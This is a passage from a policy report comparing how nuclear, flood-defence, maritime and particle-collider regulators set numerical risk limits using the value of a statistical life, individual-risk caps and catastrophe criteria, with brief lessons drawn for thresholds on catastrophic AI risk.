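Its main example is the radiation target for people living near a nuclear site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which has taken over reactor safety from HSE, starts from the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year. It assumes that a dose of one sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer, and that smaller doses add proportionally less. Dividing one by the other gives the target:

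0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medicine, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. The regulator meant the target as a level below which inspectors need not press for further reductions, but the taskforce found that operators and inspectors treat it as something to achieve. In one case, a reactor's designers added expensive filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

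The taskforce proposed that regulators should presume any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level to be ALARP. It also wanted Parliament to replace gross disproportion with plain proportionality. Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, had already called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. The taskforce wanted operators to use cost-benefit analysis more often, expecting it to show that some current spending is excessive.

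In its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define gross disproportion in law and to have an expert panel clarify what counts as tolerable and broadly acceptable risk in the nuclear sector. It ruled out changing the legal dose limits, the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, or the tolerability framework itself. Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports a think tank's finding that some of the clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late by the end of September. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue that the whole programme rests on assumption and plays down safety risks.

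The taskforce makes a good case that the filters were wasteful, and a VSL calculation would have shown this. But its argument is about how far to reduce risk below the limit. Neither the taskforce nor the government proposed letting a plant exceed the 1 in 10,000 limit because meeting it had become too expensive.

### The American scheme

The Atomic Energy Act requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The NRC may consider cost when it requires safety measures beyond that level. For existing plants, its backfit rule allows these further requirements only if they would substantially increase safety and the gain justifies the expense.

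The NRC has never reduced adequate protection to one number. In 1986, however, it adopted two numerical safety goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the added risk of fatal cancer should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the goals work out as follows:

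- prompt death: 0.001 × 5/10,000 = 1 in 2 million a year
- fatal cancer: 0.001 × 2/1,000 = 1 in 500,000 a year

Both figures are close to Britain's broadly acceptable level and are based on comparisons with everyday risks. But they are goals, so a plant that misses one does not automatically have to close.

Above adequate protection, the NRC needs a price for radiation. It measures the exposure of a population in person-rem, the sum of everyone's doses, where one rem is 10 millisieverts. A thousand people who each receive a tenth of a rem have a collective dose of 100 person-rem. The commission assumes that each person-rem causes 0.00058 deaths from cancer, and it multiplies this by a VSL of $9 million in 2014 prices:

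$9,000,000 × 0.00058 = $5,220, which it rounds to $5,200 per person-rem

The Department of Transportation's current VSL of $14.2 million would raise the result to about $8,200.

For example, a new valve might cut the yearly chance of a severe accident by 1 in 100,000. If such an accident would expose the population to 5 million person-rem, the valve would avert an average of 50 person-rem a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, that is worth $260,000 a year, or $7.8 million over 30 years before discounting. The NRC would add the property damage averted and compare the total with the cost of the valve.

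After the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, the commission used both routes. It ordered every American plant to obtain portable equipment for cooling the reactor during a long power failure, and classed this as necessary for adequate protection, so no cost-benefit test applied. Its staff also recommended filters on the emergency vents of reactors similar to those at Fukushima. These went beyond adequate protection and their calculated benefits were less than their cost, and the commission eventually decided not to require them. The outcome depended heavily on how the commission classified each measure, which it does by judgement.

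### What the overhaul of US rules reaches

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and issue the final versions within eighteen months. He told the commission to reconsider two foundations of radiation protection: the assumption that risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, and the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, which the British regulator treats as broadly equivalent to ALARP. The Department of Energy, which authorises some experimental reactors itself, dropped that requirement from its directives in January 2026.

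An executive order can't amend the Atomic Energy Act, so the NRC must still ensure adequate protection regardless of cost. The VSL calculation is easier to change. If an accident gave a million people a tenth of a rem each, about a third of what an American receives from natural sources in a year, the collective dose would be 100,000 person-rem. The NRC's method converts that into 58 deaths and, at a VSL of $9 million, a loss of about $520 million. If the commission decided that doses below 5 rem were harmless, it would calculate no deaths and no loss from the same accident, even with the same VSL.

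Scientists disagree about the risk from very small doses. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, accepts that its risk estimates are uncertain at that level and warns against adding up tiny doses to predict deaths. It still supports assuming that risk is proportional to dose, as the best available basis for protecting the public.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

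Neither a limit on each person's risk nor the VSL reflects how many people die together. If each of a plant's 100,000 neighbours has a 1 in a million annual chance of dying because of it, the plant is well within the British limit, even if a single accident would kill them all. Regulators therefore also consider societal risk, the chance that one event kills many people.

HSE took its benchmark from Canvey Island, an area of oil and chemical works on the Thames. After safety improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk of a major accident there to be just tolerable. From this judgment, HSE reported a limit in 1992 of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident killing 500 people. In 2001 it made the limit ten times stricter by applying the same frequency to an accident killing 50 or more. HSE treats this as a guideline for large industrial sites. By later estimates, about 50 of Britain's roughly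 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it.

Engineers extend such a criterion to other death tolls by drawing a line on a graph that plots the number of deaths, N, against the yearly frequency of accidents killing at least N people. The slope of the line depends on how much extra weight, if any, large accidents are given. HSE's advisers on the transport of dangerous substances added no extra weight and made the permitted frequency inversely proportional to the number of deaths, so an accident ten times as deadly had to be ten times as rare.

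Dutch rules for nuclear installations cap the probability of an accident that promptly kills 10 or more people at 1 in 100,000 a year. The cap falls with the square of the death toll, so for an accident that kills 100 or more it is 1 in 10 million a year.

| People killed | British criterion, extended in proportion | Dutch nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
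| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 billion |

Multiplying deaths by frequency gives 0.01 expected deaths a year in every row of the British column. In the Dutch column, expected deaths fall by a factor of ten from each row to the next. The Dutch column reflects catastrophe aversion, the treatment of one event that kills many people as worse than separate events that kill the same number in total.

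### Could a VSL produce these rules?

A VSL can reproduce the slope of the British line, because multiplying the number of deaths by ten in the break-even formula divides the acceptable probability by ten.

HSE's limit can be far stricter than one derived from the VSL. Suppose a chemical works benefits society by £50 million a year. At HSE's 2001 VSL of £1 million, the works would break even if an accident there killed 50 people every year. HSE would call an accident of that size intolerable if it happened more than once in 5,000 years. For the two limits to agree, the benefit would have to be only £10,000 a year, or the VSL would have to be £5 billion.

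The optimum rule gets closer to HSE's figure but would match it only by chance. For this accident, the optimum is 1 in 5,000 only if halving the risk costs about £7,000 a year. If halving it costs £700,000 a year, the optimum is about 1 in 50. The limit therefore adds the most protection where safety is expensive, because that is where an optimum based on the VSL allows the most risk.

A VSL can reproduce the Dutch rule only if it rises with the number of deaths in the accident. Each death in an accident that kills 1,000 would have to count 100 times as much as each death in an accident that kills 10. If the VSL is $13 million for the smaller accident, it is $1.3 billion for the larger one. For an accident that kills a million, it is $1.3 trillion, and the permitted frequency is once in a quadrillion years, about 70,000 times the age of the universe. No engineer or forecaster could show that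 any activity met that standard. Applying the rule to disasters on that scale, as some proposals for AI would come close to doing, would in effect ban every activity that could cause one.

Dutch flood engineers, by contrast, calculated their limits partly from the value of a life. Using a VSL this way for the nuclear rule would require evidence that people value preventing deaths in large accidents more highly than preventing other deaths.

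### Whether people are averse to catastrophes

Most of the evidence suggests that people do not see deaths in one large accident as worse than the same number in separate small ones, at least in the way the Dutch rule assumes. In a study for the London Underground published in 1995, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked people to trade deaths prevented on the Underground against deaths prevented on the roads, and deaths in one large accident against the same number in separate small ones. Respondents put a premium of about 50% on Underground safety, but it came from features of the setting, such as passengers' lack of control. The researchers found no significant premium for avoiding large accidents. Even the Underground premium, a multiplier of 1.5, is far smaller than the multiplier of 100 that the Dutch rule implies for an accident with 1,000 deaths.

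Christoph Rheinberger (2010) asked members of the public and professional hazard managers to choose between accidents that differed in likelihood and killed between 1 and 100 people. Neither group accepted more deaths on average to avoid the largest accidents, as people averse to catastrophe would. In 2017 Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed the psychology and economics research and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

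These results seem to clash with public reactions to plane crashes and nuclear accidents. Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1984 that people respond to what an accident reveals about future danger, and that the death toll is a poor guide to this. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time, yet it transformed American nuclear regulation because it suggested that experts understood reactors less well than they had claimed.

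Fairness can also conflict with catastrophe aversion, as the decision theorist Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose one of two villagers faces a 2% risk of death and the other faces none, so they cannot both die. Most people would think it fairer for each to face an independent 1% risk. The expected number of deaths would be the same, but there would now be a 1 in 10,000 chance that both die. Limits on individual risk tend to spread risk more evenly, so a regulator who sets them may have to accept a slightly higher chance of multiple deaths.

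The surveys cover accidents with at most about a hundred deaths, so they are weak evidence about disasters that kill a million. At that scale, survivors would also lose the hospitals, trade and government they depend on. HSE recognised in 1992 that the proper measure of a major accident is its "total detriment", including evacuated land and lasting economic damage, but found no way to calculate it. An analyst can estimate such losses separately and add them to the value of the deaths. Raising the VSL to cover them would hide their assumed size.

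## Dutch flood defences and ship safety: limits calculated from the value of a life

Dutch flood engineers, unlike nuclear regulators, have calculated their limits from monetary costs. How often an area may flood depends on the cost of its dikes and the losses a flood would cause, including deaths. Ship safety rules tie the number of deaths regulators will tolerate to shipping's earnings.

### Van Dantzig's formula

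On 1 February 1953 a storm flooded the south-west of the Netherlands. It killed about 1,800 people and cost the country roughly a tenth of its yearly output. The government appointed a Delta Commission, which asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be. Engineers had once built them to withstand the highest flood on record. But in tide records from 1888 to 1937, floods became rarer by the same factor with each equal increase in water level, with no apparent upper limit. Any dike therefore leaves some chance of flooding, and somebody has to decide what chance is acceptable.

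In his solution, van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, added the cost of the dikes to the cost of future floods and looked for the height that made the total smallest. Raising a dike by X metres costs a fixed sum I₀ plus I' for each metre. The yearly probability of a flood falls from P₀ to P = P₀ exp(−αX). A flood destroys everything in the polder, the low-lying land behind the dike, which is worth V. The expected loss is therefore P × V a year. At a discount rate δ, a fund that covers this loss for ever must hold P × V ÷ δ, so the total cost is

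I₀ + I'X + P₀ exp(−αX) × V/δ

At the margin, raising the dike costs I' per metre and saves αPV/δ per metre. The best height is the one at which the two are equal. Van Dantzig solved for the height, but the same condition also gives the best flood probability:

P* = I'δ / (αV)

This is the optimum rule from the first section, applied to dikes. It no longer contains the height of the existing dike or the fixed cost.

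With van Dantzig's most cautious estimates, V is 10 billion guilders, I' is 42 million guilders a metre and δ is 2%, the interest rate minus economic growth. His α is 2.6, which means that one more metre makes a flood about 13 times rarer. Then

P* = (42 million × 0.02) ÷ (2.6 × 10 billion) = 1 in 31,000 a year

According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the Delta Commission calculated that the best flood probability for Central Holland was below 8 in a million a year, or 1 in 125,000. The commission recommended a less strict limit of 1 in 10,000 because it considered the calculation very uncertain, expected dikes to have reserve strength, and thought that a real flood would not destroy everything.

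### Adding deaths to the loss

If a flood would kill N people, the formula becomes

P* = I'δ / (α × (V + N × VSL))

Van Dantzig was reluctant to take this step. He considered inferring a value from what the state already spent to save lives, for instance at railway crossings, but found that the amounts varied too much to be useful. He also tried doubling the material loss to account for deaths. For the 1953 flood, he wrote, this implied about 100,000 guilders per death, far more than he thought acceptable as a general norm. (His own figures imply about 1 million.) Any sum he found acceptable would hardly have changed the best height for the dikes, which depends on the logarithm of the loss. Even doubling the loss adds only 0.69 ÷ 2.6 = 0.27 metres.

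In the end he multiplied V by an arbitrary factor to cover both loss of life and the wider disorder after a flood. He said that the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose this factor.

Half a century later, Dutch economists had a VSL to use. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) reports a national cost-benefit study, completed in 2011, that valued each death at about €7 million (€6.7 million in the parameters published by ENW, the Dutch expert network on flood protection). The value came from a survey in which households chose between options with different costs and flood risks. The study added smaller sums for everyone else affected. On average, harm to people made up about 30% of the total damage.

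The average hides large differences between places. The best probability is inversely proportional to the damage, so Kind's figures show how much the VSL matters in each:

| Area | Expected deaths in a flood | Deaths as share of damage | Optimum with deaths left out | Kind's optimum | Optimum with VSL doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betuwe, between branches of the Rhine | 344 | 7% | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 2,900 |
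| Land near Rotterdam | 3,131 | 58% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 13,700 | 1 in 21,700 |
| Pernis, a district of Rotterdam | 698 | 85% | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 12,300 | 1 in 22,800 |

An error in the VSL would barely matter in the Betuwe, where there is usually time to evacuate, but in Pernis it would matter almost as much as an equal error in the total damage. An AI catastrophe that killed millions would be more like Pernis than the Betuwe.

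### What the Dutch study found

Kind's model was more elaborate than van Dantzig's. It accounted for rising water and economic growth, and calculated when to raise each dike as well as by how much. Van Dantzig's solution returns to the same flood probability after every round of building. Eijgenraam points out in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* that a country that grows richer should instead hold the expected yearly loss roughly constant, which means making floods rarer over time.

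Even so, the results follow a simple rule. If the best standard is a flood probability of 1 in R a year, R is about 38 times the ratio of flood damage to the cost of making floods ten times rarer. Van Dantzig's formula gives almost the same rule. Making floods ten times rarer requires raising the dike by 2.3/α metres, so at the study's discount rate of 5.5% the multiplier should be 2.3 ÷ 0.055, or about 42.

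| Area | Damage from a flood in 2050 | Cost of making floods ten times rarer | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 1 in 2,700 |
| Zutphen, a small town | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 1 in 8,700 |

A flood would do similar damage in the Betuwe and the land near Rotterdam, but the Betuwe has far more dike to strengthen, so its optimal standard is five times less strict. Zutphen would suffer less than a tenth of that damage, but its optimal standard is still strict because protecting it is cheap. Across the country, the optimal standard ranged from 1 in 200 to 1 in 159,600.

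The study changed the policy debate. In 2008 a second Delta Committee had recommended, without a cost-benefit analysis, making every standard at least ten times stricter. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, a paper on the same research, puts the cost of that plan at €11.5 billion and finds that only three regions needed stricter standards. Kind found that protection was too weak along the Rhine and Meuse and relatively strong in much of the north and south-west.

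The exact numbers were much less certain than this pattern. When Kind varied the inputs together, the 80% interval around a standard of 1 in 2,000 ran from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. *Veranderingen in inzichten en gegevens gerelateerd aan de normering* (2024), a review for the government by the Dutch research institute Deltares, calculates that the lower official discount rate of 2.25% alone changes an optimum of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,400. Slower expected growth brings it back to about 1 in 2,000. The review found no significant new evidence on the value of a life.

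### Why lawmakers added a limit for each resident

A cost-benefit optimum can leave a few people in great danger if protecting them is expensive. Suppose a polder has 200 residents and €40 million of property, and is so deep that a flood would kill a tenth of the residents. Valuing each of the 20 deaths at €6.7 million brings the total damage to €174 million. If making floods ten times rarer costs €50 million, Kind's rule gives an optimal flood probability of about 1 in 130 a year. Each resident would then have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of drowning each year.

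Dutch law no longer allows this. Under standards that took effect in 2017, nobody behind a main flood defence should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood, and all defences must meet this limit by 2050. The limit applies to a place whether or not anyone lives there. The explanatory memorandum to the law, Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Waterwet en enkele andere wetten (nieuwe normering primaire waterkeringen)* (2016), links the number to a parliamentary motion that had asked for it and to a study of casualties. According to ENW, the principle is that everyone should be able to rely on the same minimum protection.

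Engineers convert this limit into a flood probability by dividing it by the chance that a flood would kill a resident:

highest flood probability = (1/100,000) ÷ (share of those present who die × share not evacuated)

| Type of polder | Share of those present who die | Limit if nobody evacuates | Limit if 90% evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and deep | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Large and deep | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
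| Shallow | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

If no one were evacuated, the hypothetical polder would need a standard of 1 in 10,000. To get that standard from the cost-benefit rule, an analyst would have to value each death at about €660 million. No survey supports a VSL close to that.

According to the memorandum, officials calculated two flood probabilities for each stretch of dike, one that would meet the individual limit and one that was economically best. They took the stricter and rounded it to one of a set of classes about a factor of three apart. The individual limit determined the class for around a third of the stretches, according to ENW, especially those protecting deep polders. It also determined the class for most stretches on the Wadden islands off the north coast, where Kind's economic optimum was only about 1 in 300. The cost-benefit result determined the class for most other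 stretches.

Officials then made the standards for six stretches around Rotterdam and Dordrecht one class stricter, because a flood there could kill many people at once. On Kind's figures for the land near Rotterdam, making a standard three times stricter has the same effect as valuing each death at about €30 million instead of €6.7 million. This is a mild form of catastrophe aversion. Once all defences meet the standards, the nationwide chance of a flood killing 10,000 people is still expected to be about 1 in 100,000 a year, a million times what the Dutch nuclear rule would allow for one installation.

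The law sets two flood probabilities for each stretch of dike. One is an alert value, at which the dike's managers must start planning repairs, and the other is the maximum allowed. Slootjes and van der Most (2016), in *Achtergronden bij de normering van de primaire waterkeringen in Nederland*, explain that for standards based on cost-benefit analysis, the maximum is three times the alert value because building takes years and the cost-benefit optimum itself lets the risk rise between rounds of work.

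A limit on individual risk still depends on disputable estimates. In his master's thesis on the Betuwe, *Uncertainties in the derivation of the Dutch flood safety standards*, Westerhof (2019) repeated both official calculations and could accurately reproduce the economic standards but not those based on individual risk. When he used assumptions about breaches, deaths and evacuation that he considered more realistic, the individual-risk standards came out about ten times less strict than those in the law.

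### Ships: tolerable deaths in proportion to earnings

Governments agree safety rules for ships through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency. The IMO judges many proposed rules by a procedure called Formal Safety Assessment, in which analysts list what can go wrong, estimate the risks, identify ways to reduce them, compare costs and benefits, and recommend a decision. The IMO's guidelines include the same limits on individual risk for crew and passengers as Britain's HSE sets for workers and the public.

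For accidents that kill many people, the guidelines describe a method that Norway proposed in 2000. It assumes that society tolerates more deaths from an activity that is worth more. An analyst takes an industry whose safety record people broadly accept, which for passenger ships is aviation, and divides its deaths by its economic value. The analyst then multiplies this ratio by the economic value of the ship.

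Suppose that airlines had one passenger death for every $1 billion of revenue, an invented figure. A ferry earning $50 million a year would then be allowed an average of 0.05 deaths a year. The next step spreads these deaths over accidents of different sizes, using the same slope as the British criterion for societal risk. If the ferry carries 1,000 people, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 is about 7.5, and the yearly frequency of accidents killing at least N people is

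F(N) = 0.05 ÷ (7.5 × N)

For 100 deaths or more, this is 1 in 15,000 a year. The method sets the limit of tolerability ten times higher, at 1 in 1,500, and treats risks below 1 in 150,000 as negligible. Risks between these two levels must be made as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

This method derives a limit from economic value without using the VSL. If the ferry only had to break even with each death valued at $3 million, the limit would be about 17 deaths a year. The benchmark is far stricter because it is based on airlines' safety record. Under this method, a ferry that earns twice as much is also allowed twice as many deaths.

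Between the two lines, a value for preventing a death caps what owners must spend. The gross cost of preventing a death is the cost of a safety measure divided by the number of deaths it prevents. The net cost first subtracts other savings, such as avoided damage to the ship. If a fire system costs $500,000 over a ship's life, prevents 0.1 deaths on average and saves $300,000 of damage, its gross cost is $5 million per death prevented and its net cost is $2 million. The guidelines give a reference value of $3 million, which analysts should keep up to date. This value comes from an index that combines national income, life expectancy and time spent working, so it measures what a society can afford to pay for longer lives. It is not based directly on the choices people make in surveys or when taking jobs.

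Disputes have continued even with an agreed cap. In 2002 the IMO decided to require double sides on new large bulk carriers, after studies had found them worth the cost. A Greek study then reached the opposite conclusion, and in 2004 the IMO made them optional. The studies differed mainly in their estimates of how many deaths double sides would prevent and how much they would cost.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

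Applied to AI with the same invented ratio, the maritime formula would allow an industry earning $100 billion a year to cause 100 deaths a year on average. If those deaths were spread over events of every size, up to the death of all 8 billion people, an event that kills a million or more would be intolerable if its probability exceeded about 1 in 23,000 a year. But if revenue grew tenfold, the limit would rise to 1 in 2,300. The benchmark also comes from a risk that airline passengers choose to take. And the formula only sets a limit, so somebody still has to estimate whether AI exceeds it.

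The Dutch could estimate flood probabilities because they had decades of tide records. Van Dantzig still had to extrapolate a long way, since fifty years of tide records contain no 1 in 31,000 flood, and he noted that the highest floods on record were already more extreme than his line predicted. Ship safety analysts have casualty records from thousands of ships. For AI, records might eventually support such estimates for frequent, limited harms such as fraud or routine cyberattacks, but not for engineered pandemics or loss of control. Unlike the sea, attackers also adapt to safeguards.

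For dikes, both the cost of protection and its effect on risk were reasonably well known. But an AI developer may know that a safeguard costs $100 million without knowing how much risk it removes. In the first section's example of a disaster that kills a million people, spending stopped at a risk of 1 in 90,000 if $100 million halved the risk. If each $100 million removed only 5% of the remaining risk, halving it would cost about $1.35 billion, and spending would stop at a risk of about 1 in 6,600, which is nearly fourteen times higher. The Dutch limit on individual risk exists partly to prevent such lax thresholds.

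The loss was also bounded, because a flood can destroy no more than the polder contains. Van Dantzig worried about a flood so large that the country could not afford to reclaim the land, and warned that losses would then rise sharply, by an amount nobody could estimate. Some harms from AI are bounded too, such as an attack on one hospital network. Human extinction has no agreed value, and as V grows without limit, P* falls towards zero. The same problem arises with extreme climate change.

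Finally, the Dutch calculation assumed that an authority is responsible for the result. The state sets the standards, pays for most of the large dike projects and would probably compensate flood victims, although no law fixes how much. Kind assumed that it would cover 75% of their losses, and therefore added only 8% to material damage for people's aversion to risk. With 50% compensation, the addition would have been 41%. No government could promise compensation after a global catastrophe. Nor could one country's threshold protect its residents from models released elsewhere. Countries share ship safety rules through the IMO, but ships have to enter ports, where inspectors can detain any that break the rules. A copied AI model can cross borders without such inspection.

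## Particle colliders: pricing a small chance of killing everyone

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light, and newspapers were asking whether it might destroy the Earth. Unlike a Dutch flood, such a disaster would kill everyone, and physicists had to judge the risk. People asked the same question in 2008, when CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

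People worried about three possible disasters. A collision might make a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet, or it might tip empty space into a lower-energy state that spread at the speed of light. The third, which physicists studied most closely in 1999, was that a collision might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A stable strangelet with negative charge would attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it consumed the Earth.

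Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review these fears. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) judged each of the four conditions needed for a disaster unlikely: that stable strange matter exists, that small lumps of it would last, that a collider could make them, and that they would have negative charge. But the physicists did not want to rely on theory alone, so they also looked for evidence that similar collisions had already happened in nature without causing a disaster.

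### Bounds from the Moon and the stars

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei. They have been hitting the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, for about five billion years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets at any appreciable rate, the Moon would no longer exist.

Busza and colleagues counted about 10²⁸ suitable collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon (10²⁸ is a 1 followed by 28 zeros). A strangelet made there would be moving fast and would probably break up before it came to rest, so they assumed that only one in a million would survive. That leaves 10²² collisions that could have destroyed the Moon and did not, which suggests that the chance per collision is below about 1 in 10²². RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the bound on the probability of disaster is

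2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10²² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 50 billion

This bound relies on iron being a fair substitute for gold and includes collisions at lower energies than RHIC's. Gold and very high energies are both much rarer in cosmic rays, so counting only collisions that more closely match RHIC's leaves fewer of them and a weaker bound.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, assumed the worst case, in which only RHIC-like collisions make strangelets and always make them nearly at rest. None would then survive on the Moon. They turned to cosmic rays that meet head-on in space, where slow strangelets would drift until a forming star swept them up, and would later destroy the star in an explosion like a supernova. If each collision has a probability p of making a strangelet, a galaxy would lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year in this way. Astronomers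 could not have overlooked more than about 2.5 extra explosions per thousand years, so

p < 0.0025 ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁶) = 10⁻¹⁹

Over RHIC's ten years, this gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million.

The last column below multiplies each bound by the six billion people then alive:

| Evidence | Bound over ten years | Expected deaths if the risk equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron, lower energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
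| Stars: heavy nuclei such as gold, RHIC's energy | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon: gold, lower energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron, RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold, RHIC's energy | None | No limit below six billion |

The physicist Adrian Kent drew attention to that multiplication. In the first version of their review, Busza and colleagues said that two of the weaker lunar bounds left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that one of those bounds was then about 1 in 10,000. After he objected, Busza and colleagues withdrew the phrase, tightened the bounds tenfold and said that they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. They also conceded that a strangelet might live long enough to grow in a laboratory but decay before any star could collect it, and that the evidence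 from stars would then fail too. They still considered the theoretical arguments compelling.

Dar and colleagues had made a similar slip. They bounded the risk at 1 in 500 million a year and concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as their bound, the Earth would have about a 63% chance of being destroyed in that time.

Kent stresses that these figures are upper bounds, not estimates. The Moon's survival rules out large risks but is also consistent with a risk of zero, which is what accepted physics implies. Treating a bound as an estimate will therefore overstate the danger, perhaps enormously, but a regulator who has only the bound must still ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were that high.

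### Later revisions and the LHC

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. The Earth's survival is poor evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare, because every observer lives on a planet that has survived. They used the Earth's relatively late formation to argue that such natural disasters happen to a planet less than once in a billion years. Assuming that natural collisions would cause them at least a thousand times as often as colliders would, they put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion a year.

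Kent disputes both steps in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. He argues that the Earth's formation date gives no evidence about most of these disasters, since a strangelet could not have destroyed the Earth before the Earth formed. He adds that the factor of a thousand falls to ten under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review.

Dar and colleagues had already warned that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for the LHC, because cosmic rays of the required energy are rarer. Their worst-case method does not rule out a risk of about 1 in 1,000 from ten years of heavy-ion collisions there. They recommended finding better arguments, and CERN's physicists did. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues used RHIC data to argue that the LHC would be less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. They also estimated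 that cosmic-ray collisions across the visible universe have been equivalent to 10³¹ complete LHC programmes.

By then, most of the concern was about black holes. Cosmic rays might make them too, but an uncharged one would fly straight through the Earth, whereas a slow one from a collider could stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, gave three arguments that colliders were safe. Tiny black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have stopped and collected the charged ones made by cosmic rays. If they were somehow both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter during the Sun's lifetime or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable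 quantum-black holes*, objected that the last argument might not apply to black holes with other properties.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their paper. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned one below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

Both colliders have since run for years without harm. This is weak evidence about small risks, because a planet that faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction every year would still have a 98% chance of surviving twenty years.

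### Posner's price for extinction

Richard Posner, a US federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, put a price on a collider disaster in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) describes Posner as arguing that a simple framework based on cost-benefit analysis could help assess asteroid impacts, collider disasters, climate change and bioterrorism, and that all four deserved more attention.

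Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, which a hostile article in Mises Daily called an unintentional reductio ad absurdum of his school's methods. The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, summarised his case on RHIC as 600 expected deaths over a decade. With six billion people alive, that implies a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster, and an expected cost of

$600 trillion ÷ 10 million = $60 million

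RHIC would therefore pass the test only if its benefits exceeded its ordinary costs by more than $60 million. The benefits are hard to estimate because RHIC mainly produces knowledge about the early universe, which has no market price. If we assume, for illustration, that the net benefit is $100 million over ten years, RHIC passes at Posner's price for extinction.

Posner's $600 trillion comes to only $100,000 for each person then alive, far below any value that a US agency uses. The result changes when a standard VSL replaces it:

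| Value per life | Loss if six billion die | Expected cost at 1 in 10 million | Break-even probability for a $100 million benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (implied by Posner's total) | $600 trillion | $60 million | 1 in 6 million |
| $5.8 million (Department of Transportation, 2008) | $35 quadrillion | $3.5 billion | 1 in 350 million |
| $13 million (this report's usual figure) | $78 quadrillion | $7.8 billion | 1 in 780 million |

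RHIC now fails by a wide margin, and it would still fail if the VSL were adjusted for income. Average income worldwide is roughly a sixth of the American average, so a VSL proportional to income would be about $2 million, still twenty times the value per life that Posner's total implies.

Nobody could pay $78 quadrillion, but a 1 in 10 million risk is small for each person. At $13 million per statistical life, removing that risk is worth $1.30 to each person, and six billion people could together pay close to $7.8 billion. In this respect, the method suits a tiny risk of extinction better than a large one. However, the $1.30 covers only the risk of a person's own death, not what that person would pay to save their children or to keep humanity going.

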